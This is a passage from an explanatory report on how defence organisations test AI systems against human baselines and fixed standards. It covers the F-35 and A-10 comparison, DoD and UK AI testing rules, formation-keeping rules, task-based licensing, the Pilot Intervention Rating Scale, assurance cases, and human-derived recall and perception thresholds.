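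A baseline is harder to establish for people than for torpedoes. DOT&E reports that an Army experiment called Task Force XXI needed three rotations at the National Training Center just to establish how a normal unit performed. A rotation is a large exercise against a practised opposing force, so this baseline was expensive. A battalion, unlike a torpedo, also remembers a scenario when it repeats it.

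A trial designed to compare two systems may be a poor way to check whether one of them meets a fixed threshold. The National Academies' *Improved Operational Testing and Evaluation* distinguishes measures that compare a new system with a baseline from those that compare it with its requirements, and finds that one test design can almost never be best for all the measures of interest.

Suppose a team can run 120 trials. If all of them test the new system, and its true success rate is 80 per cent, the standard error is about 3.7 points. If 60 test the new system and 60 test an old one that is equally good, the standard error of the difference is about 7.3 points, twice as large. A side-by-side comparison therefore needs four times as many trials for the same precision. Its advantage is that an unusually hard week on the range affects both systems.

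### The F-35 against the A-10

The best-known recent comparison shows that a lot can go wrong even when both aircraft have human pilots. Congress ordered the Pentagon to compare the F-35A, a stealthy multi-role fighter, with the A-10C, an older and slower aircraft designed to support troops on the ground. General Mark Welsh, then head of the Air Force, called the idea a "silly exercise". The tests ran from April 2018 to March 2019, and DOT&E completed its report in February 2022. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, sued for the report and obtained a heavily redacted copy.

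The plan for comparing the F-35 with the A-10 was sound. *Value of Statistical Thinking in DOD T and E* (2016), a presentation on F-35 test planning, describes experimental design methods as a defensible way to make the comparison. The three missions described in The War Zone's *A-10 Vs F-35 Close Air Support Flyoff Report Finally Emerges* were close air support, directing other aircraft's attacks from the air, and rescuing people in combat. Each mission had two main measures of time, such as targeting time and engagement time in close air support. Each A-10 sortie was supposed to have a matching F-35 sortie, in conditions as similar as possible.

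The test team did not complete the pairs. It skipped some planned sorties, and the A-10s flew more than the F-35s in two of the three missions. Divided evenly between two aircraft, three missions and two levels of threat, the 69 sorties flown would average fewer than six per group. With six sorties in each group, a test has a good chance of detecting only a very large difference of more than one and a half standard deviations. Each sortie may have included several timed events, but events on one flight are not independent. DOT&E nevertheless judged the samples sufficient for its conclusions, and the published parts give no further justification.

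The choice of pilots raised the familiar question of which human to use. F-35 pilots had no training requirements for some of these missions, so where it could, the team used F-35 pilots who had previously qualified in the A-10 or other aircraft that did. This helps to separate the effect of the aircraft from the effect of training. But the Air Force would send its ordinary F-35 pilots to war, and Dan Grazier of POGO objected that an operational test should use typical operators. Either choice is defensible, depending on the decision the test is meant to inform. A buyer deciding which aircraft has more potential wants a test with equally skilled pilots, while a commander deciding which aircraft to call next month wants a test with the pilots who would fly them.

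Trying to make the test conditions equal also put the A-10 at a disadvantage. The F-35 had limited means of communicating directly with troops on the ground, so the testers relied almost entirely on voice radio for both aircraft. The A-10 pilots could not use their digital links, and DOT&E acknowledged that this probably slowed them down in two of the missions. A comparison between AI and human operators can be skewed in the same way if testers take a tool away from the humans because the machine has no equivalent.

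The setting was easier than war. The War Zone reports largely flat, open ground, simple mock targets and no manoeuvring ground forces. The crews used real but inert weapons on only one day. POGO's *F-35 and A-10 Close Air Support Flyoff Report* adds that officials judged most attacks from cockpit video and participants' reports, which leaves room for bias. The testers also left out the most dangerous air defences, which the A-10 was not designed to face. This omission favoured the A-10, because the test could not show the advantage of an aircraft that can survive such defences.

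The visible text does not state which aircraft did better overall. Where air defences are weak, it indicates that F-35s would need more sorties than A-10s to attack the same number of targets. It also records that A-10 pilots had a significantly lower workload when directing other aircraft. POGO argues that if the F-35 had won, the Pentagon would have said so at the top of the report. This is weak evidence, because the first point in the summary is blacked out and readers cannot tell whether it says that. POGO also lobbied for the test and for keeping the A-10.

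POGO's claim that A-10 pilots were better at hitting targets looks doubtful too. The passage it relies on concerns errors in the target's measured position, and the testers did not record how far the aircraft were from the target at the time of measurement. A-10 pilots usually flew closer, which could explain part of the difference.

F-35 and A-10 pilots suggested using the two aircraft together, with the F-35s protecting the A-10s while the A-10s attacked. Congress had ordered a comparison of the two, but the best option may have been a mixture.

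DOT&E reports that the F-35's operational tests also compared how it and older, fourth-generation fighters performed against surface-to-air defences. Comparison with an older system is thus an established part of operational testing, and an AI programme that wants to make such a comparison has precedents to copy.

### DoD Manual 5000.101

The rules for operational tests of AI do not follow that precedent. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, concentrates on the data, the model, the complete system and the people who use it. It does not call for a human baseline or a side-by-side trial with an older system.

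Much of the detail concerns data. Developers train a model on one dataset and adjust its settings with another. They share a third with the testers, so both sides measure the model in the same way. The testers keep a fourth to themselves. It must contain no examples from the other three and represent real operations, including unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs.

The test strategy must include accuracy, recall and precision. Precision, the share of the system's reports that are correct, depends heavily on how common targets are. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of targets and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of empty scenes. If half of 10,000 test scenes contain a target, it makes 4,500 correct reports and 250 false ones, a precision of 95 per cent. If only 100 of the scenes contain one, it makes 90 correct reports and 495 false ones, and precision falls to 15 per cent. If a supplier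 compared the 95 per cent with the precision of human lookouts at a post where targets are rare, the difference would reflect how common targets were more than how well the detector and the lookouts performed. Test data that represent real operations help to prevent this.

Testers must also evaluate the model as part of the whole system, and the system together with its users. The Department of Defense wants to know whether users can predict what the system will do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and react in time. Test planners must allow for the possibility that training twice on the same data will produce different models. After delivery, test organisations must support monitoring, help detect changes in the incoming data and support ways to return to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem.

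The manual's only comparisons are with other software. Test plans must identify how performance has changed since earlier tests. The manual also lists differential testing, in which testers give the same inputs to similar programs and treat any disagreement as a sign of a fault. Both methods can expose errors, but neither shows whether the system is better than the lookouts it will replace.

This omission is easy to defend, because operational testers judge whether a unit can do its mission, and a detector may be good enough or too poor for that mission whatever the lookouts' score. The manual also leaves others to set the required level of performance. Developers may repeat training until the model reaches the metrics "defined during the requirements management process". If the people who run that process have written only "as well as a human", the manual gives testers no method for working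 out what level that is, although it doesn't prevent them from measuring people as well.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as a tank detector does from labelled pictures. It does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, which the department planned to add once test procedures had matured. It therefore does not cover a language model that drafts plans for a headquarters. Buyers are especially likely to fall back on a comparison with people for this kind of work, because there is no set of correct answers to check a plan against.

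### What replaced JCIDS

In an August 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the end of JCIDS, the process that was supposed to define those metrics. They told the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a committee of senior officers, to stop approving the services' requirements documents as far as the law allowed. Instead, the council would identify and rank the most important operational problems, and a new Mission Engineering and Integration Activity would bring in industry early to experiment with solutions.

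The detailed replacement followed in January 2026 with a new manual, CJCSM 5123.01. Bertuca (2026) reports in *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process* that the manual redefined the council's role, gave the services more authority and tied requirements more directly to funding.

Reformers had complained for years that JCIDS was slow and that its documents fixed the details of a solution before anyone had tried it. The complaint applies especially to AI, because if a document takes two years to approve, the models its drafters had in mind will be out of date when the contract is signed. Its threshold may then be too easy to meet, or may measure something that no longer matters. An army that starts with the problem, such as vehicles that its lookouts miss, can test several cameras alongside the lookouts and set the threshold once it knows how well both perform.

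Setting the threshold after testing prototypes creates a risk that a programme under pressure to deliver will set it low enough for its favourite to pass. For example, if the lookouts find 80 per cent of vehicles and the favourite prototype finds 74, the programme may decide that the mission needs only 70. Under the old process, the threshold was supposed to be set before the product existed.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025) reported doubts about the reform's direction, not about measurement. One service official welcomed the speed but wondered, "Are we moving faster in the right direction?" and was concerned about whether new equipment would work with the rest of the joint force. Greenwalt, also interviewed, found it unclear how the new engineering activity would take account of the commanders who run operations. Those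 commanders would be an obvious source for the minimum that a mission needs, so leaving them out would make a good threshold less likely.

The changes that Bertuca describes affect who approves a requirement and how it is funded, but they do not in themselves make it measurable. The pressure to write a testable threshold now comes mostly from other sources. Each service can demand one in its own rules, and a contracting officer needs an acceptance criterion to reject a bad product and defend that decision in a dispute. US law also provides for operational testing of major weapons before full production, a duty that never depended on JCIDS, but that requirement doesn't by itself create a threshold to test against. Testers can report how well a unit performed its mission with a new system even if nobody specified how well it had to perform.

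That gives testers more responsibility, and the office that oversees them now has fewer staff. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He expected to save more than $300 million a year and argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The services' own test agencies do plan and run most operational tests, but DOT&E checks their work from outside. For instance, under DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the Pentagon's acquisition university, the office has the power to approve plans for live-fire tests of how well systems survive attack and how much damage they do.

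Supporters of the cuts could point to the F-35 and A-10 report, which took almost three years to write and was then seen by hardly anyone. An office that works so slowly has little influence on a purchase. But the report also supports opponents of the cuts, since the public would not know about the unmatched sorties and the silent data links if DOT&E had not recorded them. A service that tests a system it favours has less reason to record such problems. For AI, losing expert staff may matter more than losing a layer of approval, because somebody has to notice when a supplier's "human-level" score came from six people and easy pictures.

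### The British approach in JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence published its rules, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024, a month before the American test manual. They apply across the ministry and throughout a system's life, whereas the American manual is mainly for testers. Defence organisations have to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and assess the ethical risks of each project.

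JSP 936 puts into practice five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The reliability principle requires a system to perform within acceptable limits, which its owners must review as the system changes or moves to a new setting. This is close to the American requirement for testing throughout a system's life and leaves a similar gap, because the project team still has to decide what is acceptable. A team could adopt the lookouts' 80 per cent, a higher figure that the mission needs, or a lower one that the supplier can meet.

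The principle of human-centricity comes closer to requiring a comparison. Teams must weigh good and bad effects on people, and the ministry accepts that there can be a strong ethical case for using AI where it would lead to a better outcome. To make this case for the camera, a team has to show that fewer people would be harmed with it than with lookouts, so the team needs to know how often the lookouts miss a vehicle.

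## What does defence guidance offer in place of a bare comparison?

The American and British rules leave each project team to decide how well its system must perform. US defence guidance contains four methods that can help. A team can write the required behaviour as measurable rules, borrow a standard that the armed forces already apply to people, qualify the machine one task at a time, or build a structured argument from many kinds of evidence. Most programmes would need more than one method, because rules cover only the situations their writers foresaw, and a borrowed standard covers only what it tests in people.

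### Writing the behaviour out as rules

Middleton's example is an imaginary unmanned vehicle that travels with a force of crewed vehicles, warns them of threats and jams enemy electronics. It has to keep its place as the others move. A first attempt at the requirement is that it shall "maintain assigned formation position for 95% of maneuver operations".

The number makes this look testable, but the sentence doesn't define the position or explain what the 95 per cent is a share of. Suppose the vehicle is out of place for one minute in each of 20 one-hour operations. It has kept its place for 98 per cent of the time, but in none of the 20 operations from start to finish. Middleton would accept the wording in an early JCIDS document but not in a contract, and replaces it with these rules:

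| Subject | Rule for the unmanned vehicle |
|---|---|
| Position | 400 to 800 metres from the nearest friendly vehicle sideways, and 600 to 1,200 metres lengthways |
| Starting and stopping | Within 10 seconds of the nearest vehicle |
| Speed and direction | Within 5 metres a second and 10 degrees of the nearest vehicle's |
| Jamming | Line up on the best axis for suppressing the threat, within the position limits |
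| Obstacles | Obey separate safety rules |
| Out of position: movement | Start back within 10 seconds, at more than 10 metres a second |
| Out of position: report | Send a warning that gives the reason |
| Nearest vehicle's position unknown | Send a message giving its own position |

Testers can check most of this with position recorders and a clock. The rules also specify what a human crew would work out for itself, such as what to do after losing track of its neighbour.

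Middleton considers the new version unambiguous, but two of its rules conflict. Suppose the nearest vehicle is moving at 3 metres a second and the unmanned one has fallen out of position. One rule requires the unmanned vehicle to exceed 10 metres a second to get back, but the rule on matching speed limits it to 8. The rules conflict whenever the nearest vehicle is moving at 5 metres a second (18 kilometres an hour) or less. A human driver would assume that matching speed can wait until the vehicle is back in place. A software designer might assume so too, or might program the vehicle to obey the lower limit, and the contract would support either choice.

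The rules can also send the vehicle the wrong way. If the vehicle is too far ahead of a neighbour moving at 8 metres a second, it must drive at more than 10 metres a second in almost the same direction, which takes it further ahead. Adding "while in position" to the rule on speed and direction would fix both faults.

A third problem, which needs a different fix, is that the nearest friendly vehicle can change. The closest permitted position, 400 metres to the side and 600 metres ahead or behind, is 721 metres away in a straight line. If another friendly vehicle comes closer than that, it may become the nearest one, which puts the unmanned vehicle out of position even though it made no error. Naming one vehicle for the unmanned vehicle to follow would prevent this.

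Middleton's other example has a similar mistake. The original requirement calls for "adequate" jamming of "priority" threats while "minimizing" power, none of which a tester can measure. The replacement specifies when to jam, ranks the threats, and sets upper and lower limits on signal strength. But it requires the vehicle to jam at least four threats at once, which is impossible if only two are present.

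These mistakes are easy to make and hard to spot by eye. Eight rules form 28 pairs that could conflict, and 80 rules form 3,160. Middleton recommends standard templates and software that turns written requirements into logic. A program searching for a permitted speed when the neighbour is moving at 3 metres a second would immediately find none. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems also advises teams to test whether requirements conflict with each other, use formal (mathematical) methods where possible and write down their assumptions.

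But software can't determine whether 400 metres is a sensible distance. A cheap way to check is to have an experienced crew drive the same course. If the crew keeps breaking a rule and its commander is satisfied with the result, the rule is probably wrong. The exercise also gives the buyer a human baseline for keeping formation.

Rules are harder to write for the department's robot arm, which has to grasp a tool without touching anything else. They tend to be too detailed or too vague, partly because nobody knows in advance what the system will encounter.

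The contract could specify the result and let testers choose the obstacles. For example, it could require the arm to lift the tool within 20 seconds in at least 95 of 100 attempts, and to touch anything else in no more than two, while testers scatter objects that the supplier has never seen. The contract would then need no list of objects to avoid, though the test would still cover only the kinds of clutter that the testers think of.

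Middleton also advises against scoring the unmanned vehicle by the percentage of time it spends in position, because that figure doesn't show how far out of position it was or why. Instead, testers should continuously record its actual spacing, its own estimate of that spacing, and any safety warnings. Suppose the vehicle is 900 metres to the side when the limit is 800. If its estimate was 780 metres, the estimate was wrong. If its estimate was 900 metres and it was driving round a ditch, it may be working as intended. If it was actually only 805 metres to the side, the user may decide that the limit is too strict. The same record for a crewed vehicle would show whether people drift out of position for the same reasons.

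### Borrowing a proficiency standard

Where soldiers already have to meet a written standard, the buyer can start from that instead of inventing rules. The Department of Defense calls this method "human performance standards" and describes three kinds of figure: benchmarks people must reach, measures of how well they do key tasks, and measures of whether they can complete those tasks in operational conditions.

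The choice between these figures can decide whether a machine passes. Suppose a course for lookouts has a pass mark of 18 vehicles correctly named out of 20. Its graduates average 19 on the day of the test and 16 when they are tired and on exercise. A machine that correctly names 17 falls short of the pass mark and the graduates' test average but beats their average on exercise. "Meets the lookouts' standard" is therefore still too vague for a contract.

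The Department of Defense warned in February 2025 that human baselines are ill-defined, and that is still true for some tasks. It is not true for naming vehicles in photographs, which has an answer key and a pass mark, so the buyer can give a machine the same test as a recruit. Deciding whether a line of lorries is a supply column or a group of refugees probably has no answer key or pass mark, and experienced officers will disagree, so the buyer needs a panel of judges or a measured baseline. A lookout does both tasks, so one contract may have to treat them differently.

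Even a clear pass mark describes human performance poorly. A machine that names 80 per cent of vehicles correctly in the long run has about a 21 per cent chance of getting 18 or more out of 20. With three attempts, its chance of passing at least once is about 50 per cent. Letting a soldier retake the test makes sense because the soldier can study in between, but a supplier who resubmits an unchanged machine with new pictures only gets another chance to pass by luck.

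Conversely, a lookout who is right 90 per cent of the time, the rate the pass mark suggests, fails about one test in three. The buyer can remove most of this luck by showing the machine 2,000 pictures and requiring it to get 90 per cent right. This is a stricter standard than the soldiers faced, since some of them passed with a lower true rate. But the extra pictures cost little, and the buyer learns much more from them.

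The department admits that adapting human measures to new capabilities may be difficult. For example, no qualification for lookouts covers a machine that watches eight cameras at once. According to the September guidebook, a later edition will include tools for this method, so programmes currently have the principle but no worked procedure.

A programme whose standard is missing or out of date has to find suitable people and measure them itself. In the February guidebook, the department suggests that a contract might require the government to provide "typical end users" for tests of people working with the machine. The same clause could also cover the people needed for a baseline. Without it, the test team may have to use whoever is available.

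### Qualifying a machine one task at a time

Task-based certification, another method in the September guidebook, allows a machine to qualify in stages, as a recruit does. Testers break the mission into tasks and subtasks, set measures such as accuracy, time and safety for each, and try the machine in realistic scenarios that include threats and unexpected events. The machine can then enter service for the tasks it has passed while engineers work on the others.

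The Department of Defense presents this as a shift from passing or failing individual requirements to asking whether the system can do the work. The buyer can also withhold certification for any task on which it does not yet trust the system enough. For example, a surveillance vehicle might be certified to drive a patrol route and report what it detects long before it is certified to challenge an intruder.

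A vehicle can pass every task separately and still fail many whole patrols. Suppose a patrol consists of five tasks and the vehicle succeeds at each one 95 per cent of the time. If failures are independent and any one of them spoils the patrol, the vehicle completes only 77 per cent of patrols. To match a crew that completes 90 per cent, it would need to succeed at each task about 98 per cent of the time. The buyer should therefore set the pass marks by working backwards from the crew's record on whole patrols, and test some complete patrols as well.

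Certificates can specify operating conditions as well as tasks. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) describes a reconnaissance drone that plans its own flight path but strays from it and misjudges its speed in high winds. Its first licence might allow it to fly in light winds over flat ground. Later licences would allow stronger winds or ground with obstacles, but not both together, and the last would cover general operations.

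A drone that has passed one test in strong wind and another among trees still needs a separate licence to fly among trees in strong wind. Suppose it strays up to 2 metres off its route in light wind and up to 6 metres in strong wind, and its route past trees and power lines has 5 metres of clearance. It is safe among the trees in light wind and over an empty field in strong wind, but it may crash among the trees in strong wind.

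A licence can also specify who works with the machine. According to a brief from the Institute for Defense Analyses, testers might sometimes certify only the combinations of people and systems that work together dependably. Tate and colleagues add that a drone may have several modes, from remote control to full autonomy, and is unlikely to be licensed for all of them at once.

The method suits a machine whose strengths differ from people's. The buyer only has to decide whether the drone is good enough for the flights on the licence, not whether it is as good as a human pilot overall. The method requires a lot of testing, since three levels of wind, three kinds of ground and three modes make 27 combinations. The department also warns that realistic scenarios take time to develop and that judging complex decisions can be subjective. A unit also has to keep track of the limits, so a drone licensed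 for light winds needs someone at the launch site who can measure the wind.

### Scoring the moments when a pilot takes over

Aviation authorities have to make the same comparison when AI replaces a pilot. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) argues that testers must find out whether such systems provide "equivalent (or better)" performance and safety, including in unforeseen situations. It proposes the Pilot Intervention Rating Scale (PIRS), which scores the occasions when a human pilot has to override the automation or do something it failed to do.

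PIRS copies the form of the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots have used for decades to rate how an aircraft handles. The pilot answers a few yes-or-no questions that lead to a score from 1 to 10. As Defense Acquisition Magazine points out, such scales rate the pilot and the machine together, so the pilot's skill and judgement affect the result. PIRS is meant to show what the machine could not do without the pilot.

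The evaluator first records whether the pilot intervened. If so, the evaluator asks whether the flight could have continued under normal procedures and whether anyone or the aircraft was in danger. The score also depends on whether the pilot followed an existing procedure or had to improvise.

| What the pilot's action avoided | Existing procedure | Improvised |
|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience | 1 | 2 |
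| Minor damage or injury | 3 | 4 |
| Major damage, serious injury or death | 5 | 6 |

The extra point for improvising makes sense because engineers can program a published procedure more easily than one a pilot made up on the spot.

Joslin, the former military test pilot who designed the scale, later explained its scoring to flight testers in *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*. He puts any intervention during take-off, departure, approach or landing at the top level, however small the correction. One pilot's intervention scores 5 because the aircraft would otherwise have missed the runway, although the guidance display showed it on course. Another pilot had to respond to a speed of 270 knots at 7,000 feet, where the US limit is 250, and that intervention scores 1.

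Flight-test reports are often confidential, so Joslin tried the scale on voluntary safety reports from ordinary flying. A keyword search found 139. *Application of a Pilot Intervention Rating Scale to Aviation Safety Reporting System* says that 35 of them concerned a pilot intervening in an automated task, and that most of those 35 scored at the emergency level. In the talk, Joslin describes a fairly even split between emergency and normal interventions, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's result.

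Nobody had verified the reports, and none was about AI. The exercise shows that a reader can sort real incidents with the scale, but not that two evaluators would give the same incident the same score, or that an AI pilot with low scores is safe.

PIRS can compare an AI with a human only if someone scores human pilots too. Suppose a safety pilot sits beside each for 200 flights and intervenes 11 times with each. The AI's scores are ten 1s and a 6, and the human's are eleven 2s. The AI has the lower average, 1.5 against 2, but its 6 was a near-disaster. Defense Acquisition Magazine warns that the steps on such scales are not equal, so a 6 on an older scale does not mean twice as much as a 3. Testers should therefore count the interventions at each level rather than average the scores.

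Even a record with no top-level interventions is weak evidence about emergencies. If the AI needed none in 200 flights, its true rate could still be as high as about one in every 67 flights.

The count also depends on the person who intervenes. A nervous safety pilot may take over from a machine sooner than from a colleague, and one who misses a danger will not intervene, so nothing is counted. Defense Acquisition Magazine calls for testers to check every intervention afterwards, because some will have been unnecessary or made the flight less safe.

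The reviewers who do this should ideally not know whether a human or an AI was flying. That would bring PIRS closer to its stated inspiration, the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer's answers from a person's. PIRS currently resembles that test only loosely, because its evaluators don't have to tell human pilots from AI ones.

### Does a test that certifies a person certify a machine?

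Joslin gives a good reason to doubt it. To keep flight tests safe, testers plan them in detail, and engineers can write an algorithm for everything in the plan. But the crew that landed in the Hudson River after geese disabled its engines had no procedure for what happened. In his driving example, a ball rolls out between parked cars. Once it has crossed, the sensors show a clear street, but a human driver slows down because a child may be chasing it.

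A driving examiner does not need to test whether a human candidate knows that a child may follow a ball into the road, because almost every adult knows this. The examiner cannot assume the same of a machine, so its licence should cover only what it did in the test, under similar conditions. The licence should also name the software version, since an update may change any of the results.

Tate and colleagues make the comparison with a driving licence fairer by noting that the authority may consider an approved course and previous licence history as well as the road test. Even then, a licence does not mean that the driver is dependable beyond all doubt, and the driver needs a separate one for a bus or a motorcycle. A licence for a machine could work in the same way, but with different supporting evidence.

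Machines can also be examined for much longer than people, which can make up for part of what they lack in common sense. If an army has 500 hours to qualify 500 drivers, each driver gets a one-hour test. If it buys 500 vehicles with identical software, it can spend all 500 hours examining one version. Testers then have time to stage hundreds of scenes with rolling balls, test other things that examiners assume people understand, and repeat any scene that went wrong. The army still has to check each vehicle's brakes and cameras, and one blind spot in the software affects all 500 vehicles.

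Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026), in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, suggest that familiar routines such as driving exams may build public trust in autonomous systems better than technical checklists do. This seems plausible, but it could also be dangerous. People trust a young driver who passes the test partly because they know what young people are like, and they may extend that trust to a machine that has learned only a narrow skill, such as parking.

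### Arguing from many kinds of evidence

Some claims are too broad for any examination to settle, however long. A buyer may want to know that a camera will guard a post as well as lookouts do for ten years, through software updates and enemy tricks. An assurance case can address such a claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that shows a claim to be true. The paper, most of whose authors work in the Pentagon's AI office, starts from the general claim that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life.

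To build the case, a team splits the main claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support. In an example from Tate and colleagues, the claim that a drone will not crash into obstacles depends partly on the claim that it can detect man-made structures in flight. The team then explains why its evidence supports each claim and looks for "defeaters", reasons the claim might be false despite that evidence.

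The next table does this for an invented claim, that a camera will let no more vehicles pass unseen than the lookouts it replaces.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Lookouts find 80 per cent of vehicles | Scores of 32 lookouts, on day and night shifts | They tried harder because they knew about the test |
| The camera finds at least as many | Trial beside the lookouts, in clear weather and fog | The trial took place in summer, and snow changes the scene |
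| Guards act on its reports | Two-week exercise with an ordinary unit | Guards mute it after too many false alarms |
| It responds to the vehicles themselves | Altered pictures, and records of how the software decided | It has learned to look for dust clouds |
| Updates do not make it worse | Old recordings replayed with every new version | The recordings contain no new types of vehicle |

A side-by-side trial would cover only the first two rows. Someone who reads "the camera matched the lookouts" in a trial report may simply assume the other three, but the assurance case requires the supplier to defend them.

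The fourth row is often the hardest to fill. In its February guidebook, the Department of Defense explains that testers can extend results to new conditions only if they can judge whether the system made its decisions for the right reasons. Judging this requires instruments inside the decision-making software, which the buyer gets only by asking for them in the contract. The department also counts a supplier's development methods and past test results as evidence. A model that improved steadily over 20 versions gives more confidence than one that did well only in its last version.

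Simulation can supply large amounts of evidence if the team has something to score the results against. Tate and colleagues suggest building a separate model of what the system should do in each situation, which software testers call an oracle. During a test, a program compares the system's behaviour with the oracle's output, for example by checking that a drone's airspeed stays within 3 per cent of the target. The program can score a million simulated flights, which no panel of pilots could do. But whoever builds the oracle has to decide what correct behaviour is, and if the oracle is wrong about fog, every simulated result in fog will be wrong too.

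An assurance case can also reveal dangers that separate teams of specialists miss. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot whose security team looks for ordinary software weaknesses, while a safety board checks that its mechanical parts are reliable. Both may approve the robot without noticing that a specially made sticker could fool its vision software and make it move dangerously. If the assurance case included a claim that the robot moves safely when someone is trying to deceive it, both groups would be responsible for that claim, and one of them would have to produce the evidence.

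Combining evidence does not automatically make it strong. The camera's main claim needs all five smaller claims to be true. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being false, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one is false. A reader who sees "95 per cent confidence" five times may well think the whole case is 95 per cent certain.

Several pieces of evidence for the same claim can reduce doubt only if they don't share a weakness. A simulation and an engineering analysis may well miss the same fault if both rely on the supplier's description of how fog affects the camera. Avoiding shared weaknesses matters most for rare failures, which field trials are too short to measure. The Department of Defense says the method's limitations include its cost, its complexity and the difficulty of working out overall confidence.

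The argument also has to stay true after delivery. Kapusta and colleagues include a phase in which the owner monitors the system, collects operators' reports and reassesses it at regular intervals and after major changes. If a new version of the camera finds 74 per cent of vehicles, the second claim in the table fails, and so does the main claim, even though the original trial report is still accurate. Moving the camera to a snowy valley would take it outside its defined scope, and the team would need new evidence before relying on it there.

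A supplier has an interest in writing a persuasive case, so the buyer should pay someone independent to look for defeaters. That reviewer should also check the claims themselves and send back any that no test result could contradict. Kapusta and colleagues deliberately set no required level of performance or risk, and leave developers to establish the criteria for each system. A team could therefore produce a long, well-organised argument that its camera detects vehicles "as well as a trained lookout" without stating how many vehicles a trained lookout finds.

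## Can the human be replaced by a fixed numerical standard?

If an army knows that its lookouts find 80 per cent of vehicles, it can write that figure into the contract instead of requiring the machine to match the lookouts. It measures human performance once, or builds a model of it, and agrees a number with the supplier. It then tests every later machine against that number. These tests need fewer trials than a side-by-side comparison, and the supplier knows from the start what it has to achieve.

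A fixed standard looks more exact than the measurement behind it. If lookouts found 80 per cent of vehicles in 445 independent trials, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76 to 84 per cent. A machine that finds 78 per cent will fail an 80 per cent standard, although it may be better than the lookouts. That seems acceptable for the sake of a clear rule, as long as the army has also checked that 80 per cent is enough for the mission.

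### Berry's humanly achievable recall and precision

Nobody can write a specification that picks out all the images containing a stop sign and no others. In *RE for AI*, a talk on requirements engineering, Berry (2021) argues that in such cases we accept what people do in practice as correct, so the specification should measure how well the AI mimics them.

In Berry's procedure, several people classify a set of images and produce an agreed answer key. Each of them works out their own recall and precision against the key. The averages are the "humanly achievable" recall and precision for the task, and the AI has to equal or beat both. Berry credits Vogelsang with the point that the minimum, maximum or median may sometimes be more suitable than the average. The buyer therefore still has to decide which level of human performance to require, but only once.

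Berry applies this to two stop-sign finders. The first searches a large collection for images to train the second, and people check what it returns. In his example, 200 out of 1,000 images contain a stop sign. The finder returns 400 images, of which 190 have one, so its recall is 95 per cent and its precision 47.5 per cent. The low precision does little harm, because the checkers throw out the mistakes and have to look at only 400 images instead of 1,000. The second finder has to meet the human figures for both recall and precision, because it works inside a self-driving car, where nobody has time to check it. If its recall is low, the car drives past stop signs, and if its precision is low, the car stops for no reason and may be hit from behind.

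For the first finder, Berry compares human recall with the recall that remains after checking, which can reverse the result. Suppose people who search all 1,000 images find 93 per cent of the signs, and the checkers also recognise 93 per cent of the signs in the images they receive. The checkers end up with about 177 of the 200 signs, or 88 per cent. The finder alone has higher recall than people, but people who rely on it find fewer signs than those who search every image themselves.

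Berry guesses that people would score about 99.99 per cent on both recall and precision for stop signs. To show recall that high, a system would have to recognise about 30,000 signs without a miss. Berry also argues that an AI with human-level recall and precision will have no more accidents than a human. That doesn't follow, because a fleet of identical cars may all miss the same sign at a busy junction every day.

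Berry doesn't expect the numbers to be enough on their own. Whoever writes the specification also has to weigh misses against false alarms, and Berry leaves the final decision to engineering judgement.

### "If a human can see it, so should your system"

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), Hu, Salay and colleagues produced requirements that a computer can check. Their rule is that if a change in an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the machine's either. They had proposed this approach and tried it on an object detector in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (2020).

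The rule needs a measure of how much an image has changed. Comparing pixels works badly, because a large difference in pixels may be hard to see and a small one may be obvious. Hu and colleagues instead used visual information fidelity (VIF), an existing measure that predicts how good a changed image looks to people compared with the original. A score of 1 means no loss of quality. They define visual change as

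Δv = 1 − VIF

and set it to 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the image. A value near 1 means that little of the original is left. There are two requirements:

- **Correctness-preservation:** for all changes up to a threshold *t*c, the machine's accuracy must be at least as high as on the original images.
- **Prediction-preservation:** for all changes up to a threshold *t*p, the machine must give the same answer as on the original at least as often as it does for images that have barely changed. This needs no answer key, because it compares the machine's answers only with each other.

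Hu and colleagues based the thresholds on tests of human performance. They started with 50 kinds of image change from two software collections, used a checklist of hazards to find those that matter for safety, and chose eight. For each kind, they took 1,000 pairs of images, an original and a changed version, and had five people label every image. About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, and the participant had to decide whether it showed a car. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The researchers then sorted the 80,000 answers by the degree of visual change and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse.

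| Image change | Threshold for accuracy (*t*c) | Threshold for unchanged answers (*t*p) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise (random specks) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| RGB (colour shift) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

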